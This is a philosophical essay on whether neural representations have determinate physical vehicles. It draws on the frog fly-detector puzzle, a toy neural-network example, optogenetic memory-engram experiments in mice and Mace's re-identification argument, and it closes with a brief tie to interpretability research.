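# Vehicle indeterminacy: whether neural representations have a determinate physical vehicle, and what this means for interpretability research

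## What a representational vehicle is

A representation is something that stands for something else. Philosophers distinguish its content, which is what it is about or says, from its vehicle, which is the physical state, structure or process that carries the content. On a road map, the vehicle is ink on paper, and the content is that a road runs from one town to another. Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do by supposing that brains hold representations, and researchers who study artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, talk about those networks in the same way.

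Vehicle indeterminacy is the difficulty of saying which physical item in such a system carries a given content. The evidence, or perhaps the facts themselves, may not settle the question. The philosopher Caitlin Mace introduced the name for neuroscience in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (2025) to distinguish this difficulty from a much older one about content.

### Words on paper

Written words show the distinction most easily. A printed "cat", a "CAT" in capitals and a scrawled "cat" on a shopping list differ in shape, size and ink, but they are all the same word. Mace uses this example to show how much one type of vehicle can vary. Closing up the "a" to make "cot" changes the ink far less than switching to capitals does, but English readers see a different word. A password checker that distinguishes capitals from small letters would treat "cat" and "CAT" as different. Two marks are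 therefore the same vehicle when they are the same in the respects that matter to whatever uses them, even if they differ physically.

Vehicle and content also vary independently. One content can have many vehicles. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* lists ink, sound waves, lines in stone, chalk on a blackboard and firing neurons, all of which can carry the content *red*. One vehicle can also have several contents. *Situated Neural Representations* gives the example of the letters "burro", which mean butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish. You can therefore know one without knowing the other. An archaeologist can see the marks on an undeciphered tablet without knowing what they mean. When a friend remembers a birthday, we know the content of the memory, but nobody can point to its vehicle.

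The speakers of each language give "burro" its meaning, but nobody gives a brain state its meaning, which is why the content of neural representations became a philosophical problem.

### The frog's fly detector

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells using spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along its fibre. Synapses are the junctions through which one neuron affects another. A neuron's sequence of spikes is its spike train, and the number of spikes per unit of time is its firing rate. A neuronal ensemble is a population of neurons that researchers take to work as a unit.

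In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that particular neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to a slit of light at a particular angle. According to *Locating representations in the brain*, these neurons represent orientations because the cat's motor system uses their signals to adjust its movements. The neurons' activity is the vehicle, and its content is roughly that there is an edge at that angle in the world. The same source gives a human example of error, in which people trip on a dimly lit escalator because they fail to see where the step is emerging. Such errors are a sign of content, since a spike considered only as an electrical event isn't right or wrong about anything.

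A famous puzzle about neural content comes from frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from fibres in a frog's optic nerve while they used magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal dome in front of its eye. One group of fibres fired when a small dark object, 3 degrees across or less, entered the fibre's patch of the visual field. (A little finger at arm's length covers about 1 degree.) These fibres did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object, or to a colour photograph of grass and flowers, even when the photograph was moved. But when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibres fired vigorously. The researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". But a frog will starve to death surrounded by motionless food, and it will leap at a dangled bit of meat or almost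 anything small that moves.

The activity in these fibres could represent flies, food, or small dark moving dots. In a pond the three mostly occur together, so observing the fibres there won't show which one the activity represents. This is the problem of content indeterminacy. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, defines it as a property of theories. A theory of content is indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for having two or more different contents.

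Bergman's main case is teleosemantics, a family of theories that ground content in evolutionary function. He describes an idealised frog catching food as a chain of events. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of view and casts an image on its retina. The nervous system responds with a neural state, X, which makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The tongue hits the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, so the frog is fed and has a better chance of breeding. Every link in this chain helps to explain why frogs have the mechanism. On a view close to Karen Neander's, the content of X is whatever normally triggers it, so X is about a speck. Ruth Millikan's view is nearer to the idea that the content is the condition that makes striking worthwhile, in which case X is about an insect. The evolutionary story alone favours neither. Marc Artiga explains in *Beyond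 Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that this bothers people because teleosemantics allows several contents where, according to both science and common sense, there should be only one.

Neander and Millikan can disagree about what X means only because they both assume that there is some state X. The vehicle problem is the question of what X is. In the frog recordings, X might be a single spike in one fibre, the fibre's firing rate, the precise timing of its spike train, or the joint activity of all the fibres that end at one spot in the tectum, the region of the frog's brain where the optic nerve terminates. Lettvin and colleagues liked to record from such groups because the individual variations among similar fibres cancelled out, leaving only their common properties, but those variations may still matter to the frog.

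Mace points out that experiments can sometimes settle a question about content. Suppose a neuroscientist finds something in a toad's retina that responds to flies but not to small moving black dots. That rules out *small moving black dot* as its content. Such experiments help much less in identifying the vehicle, because the firing rate, the spike timing and the activity of the whole group of neurons may all change together when a fly goes past.

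### Vehicles and realizers

Zoe Drayson, in *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* (2018), argues that psychology needs to distinguish a representation's vehicle from the tissue that is active at the time. She calls this tissue the realizer, meaning the physical structure that fills the role on a given occasion. Vehicles are classified more coarsely. Two neural states count as the same vehicle if they share the non-semantic properties (properties other than meaning) to which the system's own mechanisms are sensitive. These properties may be physical, formal or functional, depending on the mechanism. Many different realizers can therefore count as one vehicle, just as many different ink marks count as the word "cat".

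Vehicles in this sense can explain behaviour that content alone can't. Lois Lane has a concept of Superman and a concept of Clark Kent. Both refer to the same man, but she behaves quite differently depending on which one is active. On Drayson's account, the two concepts are distinct vehicles with distinct causal roles in her thinking.

The distinction also limits what one can say about vehicles, as Drayson shows in a dispute with the philosopher Robert Rupert. Rupert holds that the sheer number of active vehicles can explain behaviour. In one of his cases, subjects see a face with one eye while a colour-cancelling stimulus goes to the other, and they report only a plain coloured field. The fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds to faces, is still active, but less so than when people consciously see a face. Rupert interprets the stronger activity as a larger number of face representations.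 Drayson replies that if these were distinct vehicles, some process in the brain would have to treat each differently, and Rupert gives no reason to believe in such a process. If only their number matters, they are interchangeable, and interchangeable states are realizers of a single vehicle.

I doubt Rupert could answer this without describing the process, but the same demand applies to everyone. To use Drayson's criterion, a researcher must already know which mechanism responds to the neural states and which of their properties it responds to, and this is usually unknown in a brain.

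### The same question in an artificial network

The point is easier to see in an artificial network, where every quantity can be inspected. The network consists of units, each holding a number called its activity level. Units are arranged in layers, and each connection from one layer to the next has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each incoming activity level by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. (Most networks then apply another simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero, but including it would change nothing below.) The list of a layer's activity levels for one input is the layer's activation vector.

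In a simple example, a layer of two units, A and B, receives two numbers, the darkness of a spot and its speed. The weights into A are 1 for darkness and 2 for speed, and the weights into B are 1 and 0. For a spot with darkness 1 and speed 1, A = 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and B = 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, so the activation vector is (3, 1). The next layer also has two units, one with weights 1 and −1, which computes A − B, and one with weights 1 and 1, which computes A + B.

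| Darkness | Speed | Activation vector (A, B) | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | (4, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | (2, 2) | 0 | 4 |

For the unit that computes A − B, the vectors (3, 1) and (4, 2) are equivalent because both give 2. By Drayson's criterion, they are two realizers of one vehicle. For the unit that computes A + B, (3, 1) is instead equivalent to (2, 2), because both give 4. Which of these three physical states belong to the same type therefore depends on the downstream unit.

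The state space of a layer contains all its possible activation vectors, each as a point. Here it is a plane, with A along one axis and B along the other. The points where A − B equals 2 form a slanting line, so the vehicle for that downstream unit is the whole line rather than A, B or any single activation vector. A layer in a real network may have thousands of units, and so a state space with thousands of dimensions and plenty of room for lines, regions and clusters. Drayson lists clusters in state space as the vehicles of connectionist networks (an older name for networks of this type) and refers to Nicholas Shea for the details. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), Shea had urged people to be explicit about which type of entity in a network they take to carry content.

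Someone who believes that vehicles are determinate can accept the table and reply that the layer has two sets of vehicles, one for each downstream unit, and that the weights determine both sets regardless of what researchers are interested in. This reply is reasonable for a network with four units, but it is harder to apply when thousands of units feed thousands of others.

The activation vectors in the table last only until the next input arrives, while the weights stay as training left them. Only the activations carry the information that a spot is moving now. Unit A's weights give speed more influence than darkness, and this remains true even when the network is idle. A network therefore holds information in both its activations and its weights. A brain seems to do something similar, since spikes pass in milliseconds while changes at synapses can persist. Anyone looking for the vehicle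 of a piece of stored knowledge has to consider both places.

The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies the distinction between vehicle and content to interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work and where "feature" can mean either one. The essay's candidates for the vehicle include the activations of certain units, and regions or directions in state space. According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, Fintan Mallory argues against identifying the vehicles in large language models with any one component of the architecture.

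### Why it matters which state it is

Content is supposed to help explain behaviour, but only physical states can cause behaviour. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) describes how the two fit together on the standard view, which takes its central idea from mechanical computers. In a pocket calculator, voltages affect other voltages, but not because of the numbers they stand for. The designers arranged the circuit so that the physical steps match the arithmetic. On this view, representations in the brain also interact through their non-semantic properties, in ways that are faithful to what they mean. In principle, then, someone could describe every step from stimulation to movement without mentioning content. Content adds a connection to the world. It helps to explain how a frog catches insects, while the purely causal story explains only why certain muscles contracted.

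This kind of explanation needs vehicles. If no particular state carries the content *insect*, then "the frog struck because it represented an insect" does not identify a cause of the strike. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance predicts what a system will do without identifying vehicles, by treating the whole system as if it had beliefs and desires. Shea allows that for some systems this may be all there is to representation. But such a prediction doesn't explain how the system does its task, such as whether it uses an internal procedure or a huge look-up table.

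Dropping the word "representation" doesn't remove the difficulty either. In a discussion of her later essay in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace agrees with a commenter that causal organisation provides much of the real explanation. She adds that her worries could be restated, with little loss, as worries about how to identify causal structure.

Vehicle realists hold that vehicles exist in the system independently of researchers' interests, so a claim about them can be mistaken even if it is useful. Some vehicle realists, such as Frances Egan, also hold a much more modest view of content. Egan treats content as a gloss that scientists add for their own purposes.

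Pragmatists about vehicles hold that researchers posit vehicles because doing so helps them explain, predict or control what a system does. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, suggest that pragmatism about both vehicles and contents may be the most promising position.

Which view is right depends partly on what sort of indeterminacy is at issue. Indeterminacy is epistemic if there is a fact we can't establish, and metaphysical if there is no fact to establish. Many philosophers think the word "bald" is metaphysically indeterminate, because nothing settles whether it applies to some thinning heads. Timothy Williamson thinks the indeterminacy is epistemic, because the word has a sharp boundary but we can't know where it is. Bergman takes the metaphysical option seriously for the frog. Perhaps X really has several contents, including *speck* and *insect*, and a theory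 that assigns it both describes it correctly.

Mace classes the indeterminacy of neural vehicles as epistemic, and divides it into a problem of unclear boundaries and a problem of rival candidates. She also thinks it gives good reason to embrace pragmatism. The pragmatist conclusion needs further argument, because there could be a fact about which cells or synapses carry a memory even if we don't know it. Mace argues that this ignorance is unusually hard to resolve. Scientists normally resolve ignorance by checking a result with different methods and in different settings, but she argues that those checks fail for vehicles.

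## Unclear boundaries and rival candidates: the case of memory traces

An engram, or memory trace, is a lasting change in the brain that is produced by learning and allows an animal to remember later. The zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in the early twentieth century. Engrams make a good test case for vehicle indeterminacy because researchers can now find the neurons that were active while a mouse learned something and reactivate them with light.

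In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace describes engrams as neural representations that result from learning, retain information about a fact, a feature of the world or a past experience, and serve to retrieve it. An engram is dormant most of the time. In *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*, Rugg and Renoult distinguish this dormant trace from the pattern of activity that occurs when someone remembers. Mace leaves open whether an engram is a structure, a mechanism or an activity. But if a memory lasts for weeks, something must carry it even when it is not being recalled, much as a neural network's weights keep what it has learned when it is not running.

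### Two ways of not knowing the vehicle

Mace uses the term "vehicle indefinity" for the problem of unclear boundaries, where we don't know which properties mark off a candidate vehicle or where it ends. Suppose everyone agrees that some group of neurons stores a mouse's memory of a box. One method picks out 1,000 neurons, and a slightly more sensitive method picks out the same 1,000 plus another 100. The larger group may be a better estimate of the same vehicle, or it may be a different vehicle. We can't tell which without knowing what makes a neuron part of the vehicle.

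She calls the problem of rival candidates vehicle disjunctivism, which means not knowing which of several different things is the vehicle. (A disjunction is an "or" statement, such as "the vehicle is A or B or C".) Either problem can occur without the other. A researcher might list every neuron, synapse and molecule that changed during learning and still not know which of them stored the memory. Another might be certain that synapses store it but not know which ones.

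Vehicle indefinity is worse than ordinary vagueness because the relevant property is itself in doubt. "Bald" has no obvious sharp boundary, but everyone knows that baldness depends on hair. A neuron might belong to an engram because of how fast it fired during learning, because its connections changed, or because of where it sends its signals. Mace accepts that the criteria in use are somewhat vague, but objects that nobody has a principled way to make them more exact. The sharp lines that researchers draw need not match divisions in the brain, since a significance threshold is a convention, the time scale of a measurement may come from the instrument, and researchers often stipulate which brain region to study.

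The problem also differs from content indeterminacy. In the frog puzzle, the question was which content a single state, X, had. With engrams, the content can be fairly clear, such as that a certain box is dangerous, and the question is which physical state carries it.

Vehicle indeterminacy also differs from multiple realizability, the idea that one type of thing can take many physical forms. Written words are multiply realizable, but readers know what makes a mark count as "cat". Memory might turn out to be similar, stored in synapses in one animal and in molecules in another. A full list of the forms would then tell us what the vehicles are, even though they vary. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson recommend thinking of engrams as multiply realizable "causal motifs" instead of as one stable physical entity, but researchers would still have to work out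 which features make up the motif.

### How researchers tag a memory

The usual method relies on c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on within minutes of being active. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, explain how their group used it. They took mice whose neurons make a protein called tTA whenever c-fos switches on, and injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which mammals need for remembering places and events. The virus carried a gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that forms a channel in the cell's membrane. Blue light opens the channel, positive ions flow in, and the neuron fires.

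tTA turns on the channel gene, but doxycycline, an antibiotic, blocks tTA. The researchers can therefore choose when tagging happens:

1. They feed the mice doxycycline from the start, so that earlier experiences leave no tags.
2. They remove the drug and give the mice an experience to remember. Neurons that are active during it start to make the channel.
3. They put the drug back in the food, which stops further tagging.
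4. Later, they shine blue light through an optical fibre above the dentate gyrus, and the tagged neurons fire.

The dentate gyrus suits this method because few of its cells are active at once. About 2–6% respond to a given place, compared with 40–70% in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. Sparse activity makes the tag more specific. If two places recruit cells independently and each activates 5% of them, only 5% of the cells tagged in one place will also respond in the other. If each place activates 50%, half of the tagged cells will respond in both.

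### Experiments with light

Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used the method to make mice recall a fear in a box where they had never been shocked. They put the mice in this box, A, and measured how much the mice froze, a sign of fear. The mice rarely froze, whether the light was on or off. The researchers then stopped the doxycycline and gave the mice foot shocks in another box, B. The next day they put the mice back in box A, and the mice froze when the light came on.

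Control experiments ruled out some obvious explanations. One group explored box B without getting shocks. About 6% of their dentate cells switched on c-fos, much the same as in the shocked mice, but light did not make them freeze, so activating a similar number of cells is not enough to cause freezing. Another group got the shocks but carried a fluorescent protein without the channel. They didn't freeze either, so the light itself was not frightening. For a third group, the researchers tagged cells in box A and gave the shocks in box B a day later, with tagging turned off. These mice had a fear memory, but light on their box A cells did not trigger it.

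The tagged cells can still trigger a learned response long after the mouse seems to have forgotten. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes an experiment in which researchers tagged cells in 17-day-old mice. Mice normally lose memories formed at that age. At 63 days old, the mice froze in a new box when researchers shone light on those cells.

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, gave mice a memory of something that had not happened. They tagged the cells that were active in a harmless place, then reactivated those cells with light while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, they froze more than before, although they had never been shocked there. The activity of the tagged cells had apparently substituted for being there while the mice learned to be afraid.

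The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that this worked with dentate cells but not with CA1 cells. It may have failed in CA1 because so many cells there are active in each place that the sets of active cells overlap too much.

A fourth experiment bears most directly on what the vehicle is. A common view is that memories last because learning strengthens synapses, and that this strengthening needs new proteins. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, found that engram cells with a consolidated, or stable, memory had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron's branches where many synapses sit. The researchers then prevented these changes by giving mice anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making proteins, straight after the shocks. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation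 of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* explains that the dose was important because it had to be high enough to block the strengthening but low enough to let active cells make the light-sensitive channel.

The drugged mice could not remember the training, but they recalled it when the researchers shone light on the tagged cells. In *Where is the engram?*, Ryan concludes that changes in synaptic strength affect how accessible a memory is but do not destroy it, even when it can't be recalled.

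This is strong evidence that recall by light doesn't need the usual strengthening of synapses, but weaker evidence about what stores a memory in an ordinary mouse. The tag records which cells were active together during training, and the light reactivates the tagged cells. In an untreated mouse, strengthened synapses might hold the same information. Still, something in the drugged mice must have preserved the link between those cells and fear, because light on cells tagged without shocks doesn't produce fear.

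### Where does an engram end?

These experiments identify the engram with a set of tagged cells, but which cells get tagged depends on the method. A cell has to be active enough to switch on c-fos, and at the right time. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions*, the researchers took mice off doxycycline 24 hours before training, so cells that responded to something else that day could also have been tagged.

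The virus also has to reach the cell. Light on the dentate gyrus can trigger recall, but the brain-wide study points to engram cells in several other regions. Ramirez and colleagues cautiously suggest that the cells expressing c-fos may be one component of the stored engram. If so, the vehicle might be the dentate cells, those cells together with engram cells in other regions, or the connections between them.

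Some of this vagueness may be harmless. According to *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace*, mice show more fear when more of the neurons that were active in training become active again in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. If cells contribute to a memory by degrees, an engram might have no sharp edge, just as a cloud doesn't, and researchers could still study it well. But this helps only if they already know what the cells contribute. The ranking of cells by importance would differ depending on whether that contribution is extra firing, a changed connection or a molecular change inside the cell.

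Engrams also change. In *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry*, Ko, Rong and colleagues (2025) studied how memories become less precise over time. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises their results as showing that the growth of new neurons reorganises the engram's circuitry across the dentate gyrus and two neighbouring areas, and that a precise memory of an event turns into a general gist. Mice without new neurons kept their precise memories, and mice with extra new neurons generalised sooner. This could be described as one vehicle changing its wiring or as one vehicle replacing another. Because the memory's content changes too, we can't decide between these descriptions by tracking which vehicle carries the same content.

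Sarah Robins argues in *Stable Engrams and Neural Dynamics* (2022) that changing neural activity is no reason to reject engrams. That seems right, since a river can change its course and remain the same river. But researchers still have to say which changes an engram can survive.

The same difficulty arises at smaller scales. Mace points out that neuroscientists study which synaptic processes matter for memory much more than which synapses are vehicles. Some methods label synapses that are active while an animal remembers, but the label does not show whether their activity went up or down. Researchers who favour molecules have candidates ranging from types of RNA to chemical marks on DNA, but do not know which sequences or genes would carry a given memory. Some of these molecules might only provide instructions for building an engram, in which case they would not be vehicles.

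### Ensembles, synapses or molecules

Even if the boundaries were perfectly clear, we would still have to choose between three families of models. Supracellular models take the engram to be an ensemble of neurons. The light experiments support them, as do experiments in which destroying or silencing selected amygdala cells impaired the recall of a fear. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* adds evidence from forgetting. Mice recognised an object after a day but not after two weeks. Stimulating the engram cells with light helped them recall it, and inhibiting the cells prevented recall.

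But an ensemble needs something to hold it together while its cells are inactive. *What is memory?* proposes that a memory lies in the pattern of connections among engram cells, and that this pattern can survive even when the connections have only their ordinary strength. That would explain the recovered memories in the anisomycin experiment.

More recently, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used electron microscopes to reconstruct connections between tagged engram cells in two hippocampal areas. They found that these cells did not preferentially connect to one another. Their connections had instead expanded through unusual terminals that contact several partners at once. This counts against the simple view that learning just wires the active cells together, but it doesn't refute the broader idea that connections store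 memories.

Synaptic models remain dominant. In *Where memory resides*, Colaço and Najenson explain that on these models, memories form and persist through changes in the strength of synapses. The main mechanisms are long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength, and long-term depression, a lasting decrease. The best evidence comes from experiments that change synaptic strength directly. *What is memory?* describes one in which researchers used light to weaken synapses in the amygdala, impairing a learned fear, and then to strengthen them again, restoring it.

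That result fits a synaptic model very well. But *What is memory?* uses it to support the connectivity account, on the grounds that the pattern of connections could have survived the weakening. The experiment can therefore support either account, depending on whether synaptic strength stores the memory or only makes it available.

Molecular models put the memory inside the cell, for instance in RNA or in changes to DNA. Randy Gallistel, who defends such a view in *The physical basis of memory*, thinks neuroscientists still rely on a theory of mind that goes back to John Locke and predates information theory in their search for engrams. Supporters of molecular models, according to Colaço and Najenson, point out that synapses turn over quickly, whereas DNA can preserve information for centuries. They also cite caterpillars that learn to avoid a smell and still avoid it as moths, although metamorphosis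 radically changes their nervous systems, and single-celled organisms that seem to learn without synapses. Another piece of their evidence is an experiment in which researchers injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, and the recipients behaved as if they had been trained.

This evidence is suggestive, but most of it is indirect. Memory-transfer experiments have a poor history, and scientists still argue about what the recent ones show. The moth could have kept enough of the relevant synapses. Even if single cells store memories in molecules that we inherited, those molecules may have a different function in us now.

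Colaço and Najenson also consider whether the synaptic and molecular models could both be right. Synapses consist of molecules, but that doesn't reconcile the models, because supporters of the molecular model want to replace synapses as the storage site. A more promising idea is that molecules might store a memory for years while synapses retrieve it in a fraction of a second. Each side would then have to give up some of what it wanted to explain, and the memory would have one vehicle while dormant and another while in use.

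Some neuroscientists claim that their field already agrees that ensembles of synaptic connections store memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie thought this claim uncertain enough to justify a survey of the field.

It is hard to choose between the candidates by experiment because changing one usually changes the others. *Optogenetics* summarises a study of amnesia in a mouse model of early Alzheimer's disease, in which strengthening the synapses onto engram cells restored both the spines and the memory. *An "Engram-Centric" Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* describes a case that started with a molecule instead, where extra PAK1, an enzyme, made unresponsive engram cells active again but also gave them more spines.

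| Intervention | Direct target | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Light on tagged cells | Firing of the ensemble | Signals across its synapses, and genes that respond to activity |
| Anisomycin after training | Protein production | Synaptic strength, spines, and normal recall |
| Light-induced potentiation | Synapses onto engram cells | Number of spines, and whether the cells support recall |
| Extra PAK1 | A molecule inside the cell | Number of spines, and whether the cells are active |

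Mace's explanation is that no one can change one component of the brain while holding everything else fixed. The table supports her for the interventions it covers. But the anisomycin experiment separated two things that normally occur together, since the mice lost the extra synaptic strength and could still recall under light. This weakened one candidate without settling the matter. These interventions are coarse, but more precise tools could separate other candidates.

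### Spikes, timing and rate

Both of Mace's problems also arise for a single neuron. When the neuron responds to a stimulus, the vehicle could be an individual spike, the precise timing of the spikes, or their average rate.

Two neurons could each fire four spikes in 100 milliseconds, an average rate of 40 spikes per second, but with different timing. The first fires at 10, 12, 50 and 52 milliseconds, and the second at 10, 35, 60 and 85. A downstream neuron that adds up its input over the whole 100 milliseconds will treat the two spike trains alike. Another that fires only when two spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other will respond twice to the first train and never to the second. Drayson's criterion counts two states as the same vehicle if the system's own mechanisms treat them alike. On this criterion, the two trains are one vehicle for the downstream neuron that adds up its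 input and two for the one that needs closely spaced spikes.

Not knowing whether rate or timing matters is a case of vehicle disjunctivism, but choosing one brings back vehicle indefinity. If the vehicle is a rate, Mace asks how far above its normal level the neuron must fire, and which range of rates counts as the same. If it is a spike, how closely must its timing after the stimulus match from one occasion to the next? If it is a whole spike train, the number of spikes or the shape of the train might matter. Mace and Roskies point out that researchers revise such choices as they go and may switch from a rate code to a temporal code, or from a single cell to a population.

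Engram research also faces this problem. The original experiments drove dentate cells with 20 pulses of light per second. According to the brain-wide mapping study, later work showed that 4 pulses per second are more effective in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex. So it matters how the cells fire as well as which cells fire. But the comparison doesn't show whether rate or timing makes the difference, because going from 20 pulses to 4 lowers the rate and also lengthens the gap between pulses from 50 milliseconds to 250. The finding about CA1 could also mean that the CA1 result in the false-memory experiment depended partly on how the researchers drove the cells.

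Tomás Ryan, who led the anisomycin experiment, and Daniel Burnston think that philosophers have paid too much attention to spikes. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise their view, to talk about neural representation is to claim that latent structures govern the behaviour of the whole organism. These structures could take any number of physical forms. This view suits dormant memories much better than a spike-based theory does, but it doesn't help us choose between synapses, molecules and ensembles.

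### What the working criteria leave open

Neuroscientists nevertheless have standards for deciding that something is a vehicle. Mace lists four common ones in a reply to a reader of her essay. The first three closely match what Ramirez and colleagues call correlation, blockade and mimicry.

The first is correlation, which requires the neural pattern to occur when the state it is supposed to be about occurs. Reactivated amygdala cells meet this standard, since their number rises with the level of fear. But the candidates tend to change together during learning, so they all correlate with it, even c-fos, which researchers use mainly as a marker of recent activity.

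Correlation doesn't show that the pattern does anything, so researchers also look for impairment, meaning that blocking or damaging the pattern reliably reduces the behaviour. This shows that the animal needs the pattern, or something that goes with it. It doesn't show that the pattern stores the memory, because losing access to a memory can affect behaviour in the same way as losing the memory itself. Anisomycin produced amnesia, for example, but stimulation with light could still retrieve the memory.

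The most impressive standard is artificial production, in which researchers recreate the pattern and get the behaviour. *The search for a hippocampal engram* gives a good reason to interpret such results cautiously. If researchers stimulated a mouse's retina exactly as the box where it was shocked once did, the mouse would presumably seem to see the box and freeze, but nobody would conclude that its retina stores the fear. Similarly, stimulating the dentate gyrus with light may make the mouse recall the box, while the link between the box and the shock is stored elsewhere. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* suggests the amygdala as a possible location.

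The retina example is effective against a single criterion, but less so against all of them together. Nothing in the retina has to change during learning or last until the test, so the retina is easy to rule out. Learning does change dentate cells, but it is still unclear whether they store the whole memory or only the part about the place, and which of their many changes stores it.

Mace's fourth criterion is integration. The claim that a pattern is a key part of what causes the behaviour must fit with as much other evidence as possible, both about the pattern and about the ability in question. This is sensible, but it can't be used to choose between two candidates that fit the evidence equally well. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, finds a similar problem when researchers assign functions to parts of neural circuits. They have too little control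 over their interventions, and too few constraints on the possible functions, to tell those functions apart.

She adds that persistence might be a fifth criterion for some vehicles. A memory that lasts a year presumably needs a vehicle throughout that year, but not necessarily the same one. Rugg and Renoult note that when people recall an event, the brain may store it again, so that the trace is more recent than the event. A memory might therefore survive by passing from one vehicle to another, and a test that looked for one persisting structure would miss this.

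Mace calls this epistemic indeterminacy radical because she thinks the usual remedy, checking a candidate with other tools and in other settings, fails. Such checks require researchers to know what they are trying to find again, and vehicle indefinity means they don't. Researchers can make the checks possible by treating roughly similar patterns as the same, but this can hide the details that separate one candidate from another.

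Some engram researchers share part of this worry. In *Engrams reconsidered*, a thesis written in Ryan's laboratory, O'Sullivan (2025) says that despite enormous progress, neuroscientists have not clearly identified engrams, and that it is unclear what engrams should look like. He blames a lack of theory more than a lack of tools. If he is right, the problem is serious but may not be permanent. The anisomycin experiment was informative because it tested a definite theory, that memories need strengthened synapses. Equally definite theories about which cells, connections or molecules hold a memory would again give researchers something specific to look for.

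## Whether the same vehicle can be found twice

In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that the trouble with engrams extends beyond memory and undermines vehicle realism wherever neuroscientists look for representations. Her argument is about re-identification, which means finding the same vehicle again at another time, in another brain or with another tool.

Philosophers of science call a finding robust when several independent methods agree on it. Agreement matters because different methods tend to go wrong in different ways. If three methods each have a 10% chance of producing a spurious pattern, and their errors are independent, all three will produce one only once in 1,000 times. Mace applies this to a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston's face. A single recording suggests that one neuron can be a vehicle. Finding the same response the next day is better evidence, and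 finding a neuron with that response in another animal is better still.

Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have reason to call a vehicle real only if they can re-identify it at different times, in different brains and with different tools.
2. To re-identify it, they need a standard of similarity, which says how alike two patterns must be and in what respects.
3. In practice they get this standard by coarse-graining, which means ignoring or averaging out differences so that distinct patterns count as the same.
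4. Coarse-graining may merge distinct vehicles, or discard the properties that do the work.
5. So successful re-identification does not establish vehicle realism.

Mace thinks coarse-graining serves neuroscientists well, but she objects to philosophers who cite that success as proof that the vehicles are real. She doesn't conclude that brains have no vehicles.

Premise 2 is the hardest to deny. Mace cites Nelson Goodman's warning that things are only ever similar in some respect. When researchers make active neurons glow green in two mice, they could compare the neurons' positions, their connections or the places they send signals to. They can't require a match in every respect, because connections differ between brains and change within one brain from moment to moment. A partial exception is that a researcher with a microscope over a mouse's cortex can return to the same cell for weeks by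 its location, without comparing its activity. This is enough if the vehicle is the cell, but if the vehicle is a pattern of firing, the same cell could have a different pattern. Following a cell this way also works only within a single brain.

### Better instruments

Premise 1 would fail if something other than re-identification could show that a vehicle is real. A better instrument could do this if a single reading from it were enough. But to know that the instrument detects real vehicles, researchers would already have to know which patterns are real vehicles, and for that they would need a reliable instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Mace thinks the only way out is to compare the instrument with other reliable ones, and then researchers again have to decide when two instruments have found the same thing.

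She describes a similar circle in measurement, taken from Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Anyone who measures temperature by the height of a mercury column assumes that mercury expands regularly as it gets hotter, but they can't check this unless they can already measure temperature. On Chang's account, scientists get out of the circle by adjusting the theory and the measurements until they are consistent. Mace replies that neuroscientists who tried this, for instance by looking for a lawful relation between a neural pattern and behaviour, might start from an artefact of their methods.

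That could happen, but thermometry is an awkward precedent for her because the physicists succeeded. They started with crude instruments and a poor idea of what temperature was, and improved both together. The circle is therefore a reason to put little trust in the first vehicles researchers propose, but it doesn't show that vehicles can't be found.

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, give another reason not to worry about the regress. Scientists once disagreed about whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or belong to separate cells. They settled this with stains and electron microscopes, whose reliability did not depend on either side being right. Recordings of spikes, the electrical pulses in nerves, similarly relied on Ohm's law, which physicists had established long before. This stops the regress for neurons and spikes, but not yet for vehicles,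 because even perfect voltage measurements can't show whether the rate or the timing of the spikes carries the content.

### Observing representations

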